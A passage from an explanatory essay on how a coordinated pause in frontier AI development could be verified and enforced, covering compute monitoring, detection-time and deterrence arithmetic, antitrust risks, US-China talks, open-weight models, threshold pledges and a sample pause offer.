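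Companies could also report how they use their chips, and evaluators could compare the reports with electricity bills and purchase records. Small diversions would be hard to spot. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. If the company secretly moves 5 per cent of them from serving customers to training, they perform

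5,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23

operations a day and pass 10^24 in about six days. Ordinary changes in customer demand could easily hide a shift of 5 per cent in a weekly total, so evaluators would need to see individual jobs.

States trust each other less than companies do, and each would have to search for the other's undeclared data centres. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the speed assumed above, would take about five years to complete a run of 10^24 operations. A hundred hidden sites of that size could complete it in under three weeks if they worked together perfectly, which is unlikely over ordinary connections.

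Current methods can find a large data centre, but according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), nobody has established whether they work for a site the size of a single rack of computers. This gap matters more each year because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a violation. Scher and colleagues suggest combining supply records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

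Chips that recorded their own use would make inspection less intrusive. But the technology is at an early stage, and an owner might refuse to update a chip's software. At first, inspectors would therefore need continuing physical access, which could expose commercial and military secrets.

Research is harder to check than computing, since two people can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and warns that some are not ready to use. The draft treaty relies partly on interviews, which inspectors could use because only a small number of people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of banned research.

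### What a cheated party loses

A party that keeps its word while its rival cheats falls behind until it finds out and gets going again. Its exposure is

time until detection + time to restart.

If detection took three weeks and restarting took two, a company that was twelve weeks ahead would lose five weeks and still be seven weeks ahead.

The same five weeks do more harm when progress is faster. Suppose better AI tools double the speed of research during the halt. The company that cheats can then close the same gap between its model and its rival's in six weeks instead of twelve.

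| Speed of progress | Time to close a 12-week lead | Share of lead lost in five weeks | Detection must take less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 weeks | 42% | 10 weeks |
| Doubled | 6 weeks | 83% | 4 weeks |
| Tripled | 4 weeks | All of it | 2 weeks |

The last column assumes a two-week restart. A company can restart quickly if it keeps its research teams together and its chips free, though its rivals may then suspect that it plans to break the agreement.

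*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) applies a similar formula to two countries and adds that exposure cannot exceed the time left in the pause, because the victim will restart on the agreed date. A four-week pause therefore limits the loss to four weeks, even if nobody detects the cheating. But if the victim suspects nothing and keeps renewing the pause, its losses accumulate.

Gan also accounts for the fact that a country behind the frontier learns much from the leader's work and has less to copy once the leader stops. In his main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. Judging by the size of the lead alone can therefore overstate the danger from a weak rival and understate the danger from a strong one.

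Catch-up time also shrinks while both sides comply. Gan assumes that each country's stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. The main follower's catch-up time then falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years, even though neither side has trained a stronger model. Inspectors who take ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

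Even imperfect inspection can deter cheating. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1, and cheating without being caught in time 3.2. If q is the chance of catching the cheat in time, cheating does not pay when

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, that is, if q ≥ 0.32.

A one-in-three chance of catching a cheater is therefore about enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so a government that expected disaster from a successful breach would want a much higher chance of catching it.

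As catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to keep the same chance of catching a cheat, and eventually inspection costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example this happens after about 19 months. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the start. Gan invented the payoffs and costs, so these figures are not forecasts, but they are still a reason to worry about Plan A, the scheme that Lifland's group published for a five-year American and Chinese pause. The pause would need cheap inspection, or a limit on new chips as well as on training.

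### Why competition law favours separate decisions

American companies that want to pause together also face a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh such an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could be condemned in this way. Companies that lost in court could owe three times the damages.

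A company that decides alone to pause runs little legal risk, because it has made no agreement. The risk is greatest if rivals sign a pact. Felstead considers an option between these, in which each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, who decides when the companies must pause. This is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test could still halt another's work. To prove an agreement, a plaintiff would use the same promises, notices and penalties that would make a pause effective.

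Safety may not be an adequate defence. The Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competing on price would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic, but a company's lawyers could not rely on that.

The American carmakers General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, along with their trade association, faced a similar charge in 1969. According to Time, the government had encouraged them to work together on devices to reduce exhaust fumes, then sued them for using that cooperation to delay the devices. The U.S. District Court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) describes the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls.

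A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the civil case ended in a settlement that October. Several states and cities wanted the carmakers to admit liability, but the carmakers refused because an admission would have helped those governments claim triple damages. The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

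The government accused the carmakers of delaying something that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying something they consider dangerous. A judge might well give weight to this difference. But companies planning a joint pause would also need to exchange technical information and agree on common rules. The carmakers' experience suggests that official encouragement gives little protection against a later lawsuit, so AI companies could not safely rely on the White House Accord.

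In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Six days later, subscribers to four chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argued that Amodei's essay and his rivals' same-day replies made up much of an illegal agreement to slow down (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The subscribers did not object to any company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

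This is an allegation, and the replies contained few commitments. But a public offer to slow down if others do, followed by public acceptances, would look much more like an agreement. The law therefore gives companies a reason to act first, without needing a reply, rather than promise to act if others do.

Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) called the request for an exemption a ruse, and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

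Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department could approve a narrow arrangement this way within months and withdraw the letter if companies abused it, but state attorneys general and customers could still sue. Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds would remove most of the problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he does not expect one soon.

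### Washington and Beijing

Governments can make agreements that companies cannot. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a council that governed the halt, and each could check the other independently. They would use export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed out, and could take stronger measures to disrupt a project that threatened to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead under the treaty and that neither government yet wants it, and they propose starting with transparency and building up to a halt.

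In late September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel could give early warning of an accident, but it would be little help against cheating, because a government that cheated would not report itself.

The day after the announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his explanation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

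Trump's tone was different on 20 November, after he met Xi again in Shenzhen. He said they had agreed to "joint guardrails", though China's account of the meeting gave little detail. Four days earlier, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Neither government appears to have offered to hold back if the other did.

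The United States and China would find it hard to agree on the terms of such an offer even if both wanted one. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. To Beijing, a halt on those terms could look like Brezhnev's missile freeze, because it would preserve the other side's lead. China might reasonably ask for something in return. Scher and colleagues suggest giving participating countries access to AI computing for permitted uses. Monitored data centres could provide that access without giving those countries the chips.

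### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run the model or train it further. A halt cannot recall these models. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are open-weight models that used slightly more training than the draft treaty would allow. The treaty would stop developers from training new models on that scale but would let people keep using existing ones.

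That is tolerable only while the published models are not dangerous. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, because once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people use chips as well as how they train models. Publishing weights during a halt would also give every follower something new to copy. An offer should therefore cover publication separately, since a company can resume training if the agreement is broken but cannot take back a published model.

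### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

Researchers who want to stop face the same problem as their employers. A researcher who walks out alone may lose a job without slowing anything down. In a threshold pledge, people promise to stop only once a certain number of others have made the same promise.

This removes the main risk in an assurance game, which is holding back alone. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who signs gets 4 if enough others sign and 2, the payoff from racing, if they do not. Signing is therefore safe even for a player who doubts that others will join, provided that all signers keep the promise. In a prisoner's dilemma, signers would be tempted to break it.

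Under a scheme proposed in 2026, researchers at leading American and Chinese companies would pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities for a few months. They could take leave or work only on safety. A website would publish the number of signatures from each company without naming the companies. The organisers would have to confirm that signers worked there without revealing their identities to their employers. Foreign researchers in the United States would take an additional risk, because those who lost their jobs might have only 60 days to find a new visa sponsor.

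The threshold should apply to each company separately. If a pledge took effect at 1,000 signatures and 800 came from one company, that company would lose most of its research while its rivals carried on, which is the outcome Alexander feared. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter did not commit its signatories to stop work, so it is weak evidence of how many employees would sign a pledge that did. A walkout will also slow companies less as AI does more of the research.

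### A model offer

A leading American company could put the main terms in a few sentences. The figures here are illustrative.

> For eight weeks from 1 March, we will start no training run above 10^25 operations, use no new model for AI research and publish no model weights, provided companies B, C and D do the same. The same evaluators will work inside all four companies and report weekly on how we use our chips. If they find a breach, any of us may resume after telling the others. Otherwise the halt ends on 26 April unless all four of us renew it. We will begin once the Justice Department has said it does not intend to challenge this plan.

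If evaluators need two weeks to find and confirm a breach, and the company needs two weeks to restart, it is exposed for four weeks. In that time a rival could close a third of a twelve-week lead at the present speed of progress, or two-thirds if that speed doubles.

| Term | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|
| Limit on training | Better algorithms can produce a stronger model within the limit |
| Limit on internal use | Companies may disagree about what counts as a new model |
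| No publication of weights | People can still use and modify models already published |
| Three named rivals | A company outside the halt, perhaps in China, may catch up |
| Shared evaluators and weekly reports | Evaluators may miss rented or undeclared chips |
| Right to resume after a breach | A false alarm could end the halt |
| Eight weeks, renewable | Researchers may achieve little in that time, and any one company can refuse to renew |
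| Justice Department's assurance | States and customers can still sue |
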